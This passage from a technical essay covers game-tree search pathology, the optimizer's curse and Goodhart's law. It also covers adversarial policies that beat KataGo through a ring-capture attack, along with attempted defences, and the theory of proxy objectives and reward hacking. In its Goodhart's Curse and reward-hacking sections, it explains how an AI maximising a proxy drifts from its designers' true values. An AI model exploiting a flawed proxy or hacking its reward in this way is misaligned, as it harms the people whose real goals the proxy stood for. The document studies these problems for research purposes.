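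Nau's explanation was that nearby chess positions have similar values. One move changes little on the board, so a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. To test this, Nau kept the rules of Pearl's game but changed how the board was filled. Each branch of the game tree got a value of +1 or −1 at random, and a square contained a 1 if the values along the path to it summed to more than zero. Two boards one move from the same position therefore shared most of their path. In this modified game, deeper search helped at every size Nau tried.

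Kaindl observed that the count of 1s is also much more accurate in the modified game than in Pearl's. With 13 moves left, it gives 91% correct choices at one ply in the modified game and 62% in Pearl's. Some of the improvement might therefore come from having a better evaluation to begin with.

Pearl doubted that chess positions were similar enough for this explanation to work, since one stupid move can spoil almost any position. Kaindl replied that a full search consists mostly of stupid moves. If White is already a queen and a rook ahead in some line of the search, one more ordinary mistake by White probably won't change who is winning. Most positions at the bottom of the tree are therefore lopsided, and even a crude count of material is enough to tell who is winning. Beal found support for this in the endgame of king and pawn against king, where a complete database gives the true results.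 Wins and losses were clustered closely enough for deeper search to help.

Kaindl thought that similarity alone couldn't account for a gain as large as Belle's. In the modified game, 10 extra plies raised the share of correct choices only from 91% to 98.6%. Kaindl proposed that material is a good guide in quiet positions but misses tactics, which search can find. If a pawn attacks two rooks at once, the material is still level, and the program has to search a few more plies to find that one rook is lost. Kaindl built a mathematical model of this explanation but couldn't solve it, so the explanation remained a conjecture.

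The errors also tend to be similar. If an evaluation overrates every position at the bottom of the tree by about half a pawn, the backed-up value is wrong but the search still chooses the same move. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko found something like this in the endgame of king and rook against king. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) describes their finding that deeper search could make the evaluation less accurate while improving the moves.

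### Pathology in real games

In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues tested the main explanations together. Their simulations varied the number of moves in each position, how similar nearby positions are, and how many different values the evaluation can give. Pathology was worst with many moves, little similarity and few values. An evaluation with few values produces more ties, and more moves give minimax more chances to pick up an error.

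They then turned to two chess endgames, the 8-puzzle and kalah, and found positions in all of them where looking further ahead made the decision worse:

- In the chess endgames, deeper search helped overall, but between 5.5% and 9.2% of positions were pathological.
- In the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides numbered tiles into order, 19.7% of positions were pathological. No opponent is needed for the effect.
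- In kalah, pathology occurred consistently throughout the game when there were enough moves to choose from.

Zuckerman and colleagues, who report these figures, call kalah the first real game in which anyone had found pathology throughout, but the experimenters modified the game. They stopped play after a fixed number of moves, removed the rule that grants extra turns, and let players "move" from an empty pit, which does nothing. These changes made the tree uniform, like the artificial trees in which pathology is common. The chess result is probably better evidence about ordinary play, and it suggests that the many good effects of an extra ply outweigh the occasional bad one.

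### Monte Carlo search

Monte Carlo tree search averages the values it finds instead of taking maxima and minima, so it might seem less likely to multiply errors in this way. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found that it can fail too. They studied UCT, the most widely used version, which follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c√(log N / n)

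where Q is the move's average value, n and N count the visits to the move and to the current position, and a larger c spreads the visits more evenly.

Their artificial games have only wins and losses. In a won position, one move, chosen at random, always keeps the win, and each of the others loses with probability γ, called the critical rate. Every move wins if γ = 0, and only one does if γ = 1, as in the earlier table of multiplying errors. The games can be very long because the computer can generate each part of the tree when the search reaches it.

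To give the search realistic errors, Nguyen and Ramanujan collected about 100,000 chess positions each from random play and strong play, all 10 plies into the game. They used a 20-ply Stockfish 13 search to decide which side was winning, and compared the result with Stockfish's evaluation without search, with its neural network off. The scores for winning and losing positions overlapped considerably, especially in the positions from strong play. In the artificial games, the program evaluated each position by drawing a score at random from the matching set, winning or losing.

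For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games, normally 50 plies deep, and let UCT search between 10 and 100,000 positions. The results depended mainly on the critical rate:

| Critical rate | Effect of searching more positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Worse choices at every setting they tried |
| 0.9 | Worse choices mainly with many moves or a large c |
| 0.5 | Almost no pathology |

At γ = 1, the program could choose well after examining 100 positions but worse after examining 10,000. Scores taken from an Othello program gave similar results, as did games 200 and 2,000 plies deep.

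Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that exploration can cause pathology without any errors in the evaluation. If γ = 1 and the search will examine N positions, this happens whenever

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

With c this large, the search tries every move about equally often and fills the tree level by level. Suppose White has one winning move and one losing move, and every position offers two moves. The table gives the percentage of positions that are truly won for White at each level below those moves:

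| Plies further on | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 31.25 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 68.75 | 65.63 | 3.13 |

The difference halves at every ply, while the number of positions doubles. The deepest levels therefore dominate the average, even though they provide almost no information about which move was better. The choice can then depend on which positions the search happened to reach last. Given the same perfect values, minimax would pick the better move, because it would ignore the lines in which one side blunders.

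For a search of 10,000 positions, the formula requires c to be over 230,000, but programs usually set it near 1. The proof alone is therefore no reason to distrust a normal program. The experiments are more worrying, because pathology appeared in them at much lower values of c than the proof requires.

How far these results apply to chess depends on two features of the model. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates for real chess positions, using about 20,000 positions for each kind of play and stage of the game, and found that 40–50% had a rate above 0.9. But they used only the sign of Stockfish's score, so a move that changed the score from slightly above zero to slightly below it counted as losing a won game, even though both positions would probably be drawn. The artificial games also give every position an independent error, while a real evaluation that misjudges a position usually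 misjudges the next one in much the same way. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT behaves pathologically in real games, and recommend that users plot its performance against search time to find out.

The longer version of *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports that minimax with alpha-beta pruning was also pathological in these games, mostly when γ was at least 0.7. The evaluation could give many different values, so a finely graded evaluation doesn't always prevent pathology. But UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's game, on boards that allowed at most 20 moves.

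### Other ways of combining values

If minimax magnifies errors, a different back-up rule might avoid this. One candidate is the product rule, which Chi and Nau tried in kalah. If a player can choose between two moves with winning chances of 0.6 and 0.5, minimax gives 0.6, while the product rule gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 because it also counts the second move.

In Pearl's game the product rule removed the pathology. Nau found that, with 13 moves left, it chose correctly 62% of the time at one ply and 68% at 11 plies, compared with 52% for minimax at 11 plies. In the modified game the two rules performed almost equally well.

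The product rule's better choices produced surprisingly few extra wins. Nau played it against minimax in 3,200 games of 10 moves at each search depth. With the count of 1s as the evaluation function, the product rule won between 47.8% and 54.0% of games at the depths where the two rules could choose different moves. When both programs searched six plies, they could differ only in the first three turns, because both played perfectly after that. A player who gained an advantage in those turns could still lose it before perfect play began.

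Many of the games were also decided by who moved first. Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013), in *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, a paper written in the mid-1980s, therefore had the programs play each board twice, swapping who started. They counted only pairs in which the same program won both games. They also tried a rule between minimax and the product rule, which they called average propagation. The table gives the percentage of these pairs won by the first program named:

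| Plies searched | Product against minimax | Average against minimax | Average against product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 59.9 |
| 4 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 50.3 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| 6 | 61.4 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| 7 | 55.4 | 65.1 | 68.3 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 73.7 |

Nau, Purdom and Tzeng had expected an intermediate rule to do well. Minimax would be right if the program's estimate of each position never changed, and the product rule would be right if every estimate became exact after the program's first move. A real program falls between these extremes because it searches again on each turn and its estimates gradually improve. But the advantage didn't carry over to Othello, where minimax did markedly better than both alternatives.

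Wilson and colleagues proposed error-minimising minimax, which keeps the ordinary minimax value but also tracks how likely it is to be wrong. At each position, it compares the search result with a direct evaluation and keeps whichever has the lower estimated error. In the earlier example, the search would judge a position lost with a 19% error. If the direct evaluation agrees, the program uses the evaluation's 10% error instead. If one move from the position one ply higher leads here and so looks winning, while the only other move looks losing with a 9% error, the estimated error in judging that higher position won is 0.10 × 0.91 = 9.1%, instead of 0.19 × 0.91 = 17.3%.

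Zuckerman and colleagues tested this on 5,000 of Pearl's games with 11 moves and an evaluation that was wrong 20% of the time. At seven plies, the new method made over 20% more correct choices than minimax. It also won more games of modified kalah at every depth they tried. But in the earlier experiments by Wilson and colleagues, the product rule did slightly better when the evaluation was the natural one, counting squares.

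The new method assumes that errors are independent, which is seldom true in games where nearby positions resemble each other. It also needs an estimate of how often the evaluation is wrong. For kalah, Zuckerman and colleagues found a usable estimate by trial and error.

All these alternatives are also slower than minimax because they cannot use alpha-beta pruning in its ordinary form. The product and average rules use every value in the tree, and error-minimising minimax needs every branch to calculate its error. The experiments compared programs at equal depth, but given equal time, minimax with pruning could search up to about twice as many plies. In chess, where each extra ply made Belle much stronger, that extra depth would outweigh a modest improvement in how the values are combined.

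## Why does choosing the highest score favour overestimates?

However a search combines its values, it plays the move with the highest one. Suppose a chess program has 30 equally good moves, and its evaluation is right on average but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one pawn. The highest of the 30 scores will be about two pawns too high, because the top-scoring move is usually one the evaluation has overrated. The same thing happens when people score investments, job applicants or plans and choose the highest scorer.

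### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that people who choose the option with the highest score should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. Auction theorists already knew a version of this effect, called the winner's curse. If all the bidders have to guess what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose there are 100 options. Each has a true value V and an error X, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. We see only each option's score, S = V + X, and choose the option with the highest score.

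1. The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The top score therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55.
3. V and X have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. The chosen option is therefore worth 1.77 on average.

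| Number of options | Average top score | Average true value of the option chosen | Average true value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between the top-scoring option's score and its true value grows with the number of options, but so does its true value. An option with score s is worth s/2 on average, so a higher score always means a higher expected value, and the top-scoring option is still the best choice. Choosing at random would give 0 on average instead of 1.77. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments that compare treatments, where the loss from a wrong choice depends only on which treatment we choose, not on how much we overestimated it.

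The harm here is disappointment. A company that budgets for 3.55 will be short of money when it gets 1.77. It could avoid this by halving every estimate, which would not change the order of the options.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's paper understated the disappointment, but their 2007 correction gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. If all three are worth the same, the average disappointment is 0.85. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring values, it falls to 0.54, and the best option gets the top score 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

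### When some estimates are less reliable than others

Suppose we add an option whose value is known to be 2. The highest-scoring of the 100 uncertain options will usually score higher, at about 3.55, but is worth only 1.77 on average, so choosing the highest score is now often a mistake. A chess program has a similar problem when it can force a draw, whose value is known, but has only rough estimates for the many ways of playing on.

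*Goodhart's Curse*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, gives a more extreme example. Five actions are each worth $10, and our estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five each lose $20, and our estimates of these have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate in the first group will be about $12, and the highest in the second about $96. If we choose the action with the highest estimate, we will pick a losing action about 90% of the time and lose about $17 on average, compared with $5 if we choose at random.

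Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* sets out, is to combine each estimate with what we knew beforehand. If true values average 0 with variance v, and an estimate has an error variance of w, the expected true value is

v/(v + w) × score

With v = 1, an option that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 is worth 1.5 on average, and one that scores 5 with an error variance of 9 is worth 0.5. The formula therefore reverses their ranking. If every estimate were equally reliable, it would multiply all the scores by the same fraction and the ranking would stay the same.

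The remedy works only if v and w are right. If we think an estimate is more reliable than it is, we won't reduce it enough, and the option may still have the highest score. Arbital warns that a search over a very large number of options will tend to find such mistakes too.

### Extreme scores and heavy tails

The ranking can also fail when all the estimates are equally reliable, if very large errors are common enough. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain why normally distributed errors are fairly harmless. Of the errors that are at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. A very high score therefore usually combines a high true value with a large error, because an enormous error alone is much less likely. In a heavy-tailed distribution, enormous errors are far more common, and one can account for the whole score.

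Suppose half the positions a program could reach are won (true value 1) and half are lost (true value 0). The evaluation adds an independent error to the true value. The table shows what percentage of the positions scoring above each threshold are won, for three kinds of error with standard deviations of about 1. The exponential error exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

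| Positions that score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87 | 73 | 89 |
| 3 | 94 | 73 | 77 |
| 5 | 99 | 73 | 66 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 73 | 58 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | 73 | 51 |

To score above 10, a won position needs an error above 9 and a lost one needs an error above 10. If errors are normal, an error above 10 is nearly 15,000 times rarer than one above 9, so almost every position with such a score is won. If errors follow a power law, it is only about 1.4 times rarer. At a score of 100, the errors needed are almost equally likely, so the score barely helps to distinguish won positions from lost ones. A program whose evaluation has power-law errors should therefore prefer a position that scores 2.1, which is won 93% of the time, to one that scores 100.

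Limiting the scores to a fixed range wouldn't help. If the program put its power-law scores through an S-shaped curve, so that they all lay between 0 and 1, their order would stay the same, and only about half of the highest-scoring positions would be won.

Thomas and Kwa proved a general version of this result for true values and errors that are independent. The errors must be subexponential, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed, and the true values must have a sufficiently lighter tail. Under these conditions, as the minimum score rises, the average true value of the options that meet it returns to the average for all options. If the errors instead have a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, as normal errors do, the average true value keeps rising towards its maximum. Extreme scores are also safe to choose if the true values have a much heavier tail than the errors, because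 those scores mostly come from extreme true values.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how closely scores and true values are correlated among the top-scoring options. When the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, this correlation can become negative. Selecting more strictly then lowers the average true value. As a rough limit for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest taking no less than the top 14%, even if the correlation over all options is 0.99. Taking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

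A vanishing correlation between score and true value may be harmless. When true values and errors are normally distributed, the correlation among the top scores also falls to zero, very slowly, because those scores differ so little, but the average true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. They showed that the true values and errors needn't be independent, as long as they are jointly normal and the true values vary more than the errors.

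If errors are independent of the true value, even the strictest selection does no worse on average than choosing at random. If errors tend to be largest for the worst options, selection can do much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the true value can't go below 0 and options near 0 tend to have the largest errors. Selecting for high scores then drives the average true value down to 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the average true value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. The error distributions differ only in their tails, which are heaviest for the worst options.

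El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes gradually shift towards whatever it has shown them. The measure of satisfaction used to choose between versions of the program underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions, measured satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a real satisfaction of 986, while the highest real satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

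Which of these cases applies depends on how the errors are distributed at the extremes, where we usually have the least data. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI, nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm, because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that harm is a plausible default. The theorems don't establish this, since they cover only particular distributions, some of which are benign, but they do show that a high overall correlation doesn't rule out harm.

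### Goodhart's Curse and four kinds of failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. Suppose an AI maximises a proxy U that its designers hoped would match their true values V. Even if U is right on average, the AI will tend to find outcomes where U is higher than V. This happens even if the AI isn't hostile, because it is only looking for high values of U. A more capable AI can search more options, so it has more chances to find such errors.

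Yudkowsky argues that even if the AI treats U as an uncertain estimate of V and improves it as it learns, the designers still have to define what the AI is estimating. The AI can correct its mistakes about that definition, but if the definition itself is wrong, the AI won't discover that by learning more.

According to Arbital, nobody had yet worked out exactly when the curse applies, and the researcher Scott Garrabrant observed that choosing the highest score works well in the normal case. The later results on tails give some of the missing conditions. Choosing the highest of many unbiased but noisy scores leads to disappointment on average, but whether it also leads to a bad choice depends on how the errors are distributed.

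In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways maximising a proxy can fail. In the first, which they call regressional, selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. All the examples with independent errors are of this kind, including the chess program with 30 equal moves.

The failure is extremal if the proxy works in ordinary cases but fails in the unusual ones where it gives the highest scores. In most chess positions, capturing a pawn improves the chance of winning. But if Black has only a king and one pawn left, capturing the pawn may leave Black with no legal move, which is stalemate. A program that counted pieces without checking for stalemate would capture the pawn and draw a game it could have won. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model with almost no average error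 on past data. The model predicts an excellent result for the option it rates highest, but that option is worth nothing.

In a causal failure, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Strong chess players usually give up a queen only when they see that doing so wins. An evaluation fitted to their games might therefore rate being a queen down as good, and a program using it would give its queen away for nothing. Buro avoided training Logistello on experts' games for a related reason.

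In the fourth kind, adversarial failure, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. In a game, the opponent can look for positions that the evaluation overrates and steer towards them. The clearest example comes from KataGo.

### How weak opponents beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. This adversary learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo rather than against itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It searched its own moves in the usual way but used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

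The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules used. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A new adversary trained against the patched version of KataGo found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary was not good at Go in general and lost even to human amateurs.

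KataGo measures search in visits, the number of times it follows a line down its search tree before choosing a move. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of its games against this adversary. It lost 82% with a million visits and still lost 72% with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

More search helped only a little, because the evaluation made the same mistake throughout the tree. In the previous section, an error shared by every position was harmless because it didn't change which move was best. Here, the error hid the difference between moves that would save the ring and moves that would lose it, because KataGo scored the positions after both as almost certain wins. Its scores barely favoured the saving moves until the search could reach the capture.

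Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except against versions of KataGo that used very little search. But after more training, the adversary learned a slightly different form of the attack and began to win again.

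In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks, which had more of this training, and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's main developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local way of judging groups that fails for large rings. Each row of the table gives the best result against that program by an adversary using a version of the ring attack. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

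| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
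| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, but none stopped them. The transformer was vulnerable too, so convolutional networks are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its blind spots. They also found a new weakness that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and an adversary that exploited it beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

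Defending against any one attack took little computing power, but each defended program lost to a slightly different attack, even though people find all the versions about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much wider range of attacks might eventually work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so it's uncertain how well current versions would resist. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in July 2026. Shin concentrated on territory in the deciding game, so he seems to have won it through good ordinary play rather than the ring attack. He noticed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks when it was behind, which may be because it learned from games against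 equally strong opponents and so doesn't play for the mistakes a human might make.

A month later, Ke Jie, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said this could work even with a nine-stone handicap in the program's favour. Pelrine had already beaten a KataGo bot that had the same handicap, though Ke's remark is not a test of the latest programs.

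## When does maximising a partly right objective make things worse?

In most of the previous section's examples, a score was the true value plus a random error. A proxy can also be systematically wrong, because it leaves out something that matters or gives it the wrong weight. Whether maximising such a proxy does harm depends on which choices are available and how far the maximising goes.

### Leaving out something that matters

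*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. True utility rises with every attribute, but each one uses up limited resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum. The designer gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to increase the proxy.

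One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers settle for a proxy that adds only revenue and engagement.

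Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can go below 0. The table shows what happens as the system gradually shifts attention from the second pair to the first.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
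| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up a little diversity raises revenue by about seven times the amount given up. By the time the proxy reaches 14, it raises revenue by only about a seventh of the amount given up, but the system keeps reducing diversity because the proxy doesn't include it. Gaining the last 1% of the proxy lowers true utility by nearly two units.

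Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles on a state with the highest possible proxy score, every attribute outside the proxy must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that because the proof doesn't use the true utility, it also covers a proxy that was only ever correlated with the goal. For example, if only x matters but the proxy is y, maximising y drives x to its minimum.

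Maximising a proxy can drive the attributes it leaves out to their minimum and still produce the best outcome. In one of Neth's examples, x and y add up to at most 5, the true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither x nor y can go below 0, maximising the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximises the true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that driving the other attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal".

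The model also assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, which often isn't so. A chess evaluation that counts only material leaves out king safety, but a player who neglects the king often loses material soon afterwards. A program with this evaluation that searches far enough to see that loss will still protect its king to some extent.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Neth uses a simpler example to ask when the result is actually worse. The two attributes, x and y, might be happiness and beauty. Neither can go below 0, and limited resources mean that

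2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The true utility is x + y, but the proxy is only x because beauty, y, is hard to measure. In the best state, x and y are both log₂ 10, or about 3.32, so the true utility is about 6.64. The proxy is highest when y = 0, because 2ʸ then takes up only 1 of the available 20 and leaves 19 for 2ˣ. In that state, x and the true utility are both log₂ 19, or about 4.25.

If the world starts at (3, 3), maximising the proxy lowers the true utility from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), the true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing, but stopping at x = 4 would be better still. From (2, 2), x can rise to 4 without any loss of y, because 2⁴ + 2² = 20, and this gives a true utility of 6. Reducing y from 2 to 0 after that adds only 0.25 to x.

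The damage is limited here because y can't go below 0. If y could fall to −10, maximising x would raise x only to 4.32 and reduce true utility to about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, for unlimited loss. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and that resources allow, ignoring the minimums, is closed and bounded. Roughly, if we keep changing the world in one direction, either the resources run out or utility drops below the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy would push true utility below any level we name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

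Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong as a test of whether a proxy does harm. It's too weak because the example satisfies it from both starting points, although true utility falls only from (3, 3). It's too strong because no utility with a lower limit can satisfy it. Suppose we replace x + y with

1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾)

which always lies between 0 and 1. All the states stay in the same order, and maximising x from (3, 3) still makes things worse, but Compactness no longer holds. This second objection matters only if we want the condition to cover ordinary harm. Unlimited loss is impossible when utility has a lower limit, so a condition for unlimited loss ought to fail there.

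Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best state, at least one attribute outside the proxy is above its minimum. Actual Balance holds if some attribute outside the proxy starts above its minimum, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

| Condition | Result of maximising the proxy | What it needs from the true utility | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
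|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Unlimited loss, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough | Its scale | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Worse than the start | Its order | Holds | Fails |
| Minimal Balance | Not the best possible | Only its best states | Holds | Holds |

Compactness still holds after a positive affine transformation, but the S-shaped formula shows that it can fail after other changes that preserve order. Actual Balance depends only on how other states compare with the starting state, so knowing the order is enough to check it. To check Minimal Balance, we only need to know which states are best.

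Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since it states directly that losing the omitted attribute would be worse than leaving things alone. Finding out whether that's true in a given case is hard. In Neth's example of a university department that maximises its number of publications, we would have to know that a department whose papers had no significance would be worse than the present one, however many papers it published. Neth also stresses that these results concern only where the maximising ends up, not how soon it starts to do harm.

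Even a harmful proxy may be worth using if finding out the true utility takes a lot of resources. In the example, maximising x instead of x + y yields 4.25 units rather than 6.64, a loss of about 2.4. If measuring beauty used resources worth more than that, maximising the proxy would be better than measuring it, though from (3, 3) doing nothing would be better still.

### Giving everything the wrong weight

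A proxy can also include every attribute but combine them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that for any state on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some proxy that increases with every attribute has its highest value there. The most harmful of these proxies therefore leads to the worst state on the frontier, but none can lead anywhere worse.

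In Neth's example, the worst state on the frontier has a true utility of 4.25, the same as when the proxy leaves out y completely. It takes a large error in the weights to get there:

| Proxy | x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2x + y | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 9x + y | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19x + y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving x twice its proper weight reduces the true utility by less than 3%. The loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the true utility is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y. On this curved frontier, maximising the proxy reduces the true utility by about 10%. If the limit were x + y ≤ 5, the frontier would be a straight line, and maximising the proxy would move everything from x to y and halve the true utility, from 10 to 5. The theorem shows that a harmful set of weights exists, but not that a typical error in the weights does much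 harm.

### Can a proxy avoid every conflict?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe to maximise by any method. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise the two functions are unhackable, and raising one reward can never lower the other. A tie under either function doesn't count as opposite orders.

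In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms and gets a reward for each room it cleans. The table gives the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The proxy is higher for the attic alone than for the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | The proxy is higher for the attic and bedroom than for the kitchen alone |

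The proxies in the first and third rows are safe only because the robot has just eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. If it can also act at random, both proxies conflict with the true reward. In the first row, cleaning the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only if it lands heads averages 0.5 under both rewards. The coin toss therefore has a higher proxy reward, although cleaning the kitchen is better.

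Two reward functions conflict if switching from one policy to another can raise the value under one function while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) are available, two reward functions conflict unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

In chess, a proxy that scores draws as losses never reverses the order of two results. But a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing under the true utility, and the same as a certain loss under the proxy. Any gamble between those two, such as a 25% chance of winning and a 75% chance of losing, is therefore worse than the draw but has a higher proxy score. To rule out such reversals, each policy must be worth the same mixture of the best and worst policies under both rewards, and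 then the two rewards rank all policies identically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to fix the scale of utility in much the same way.

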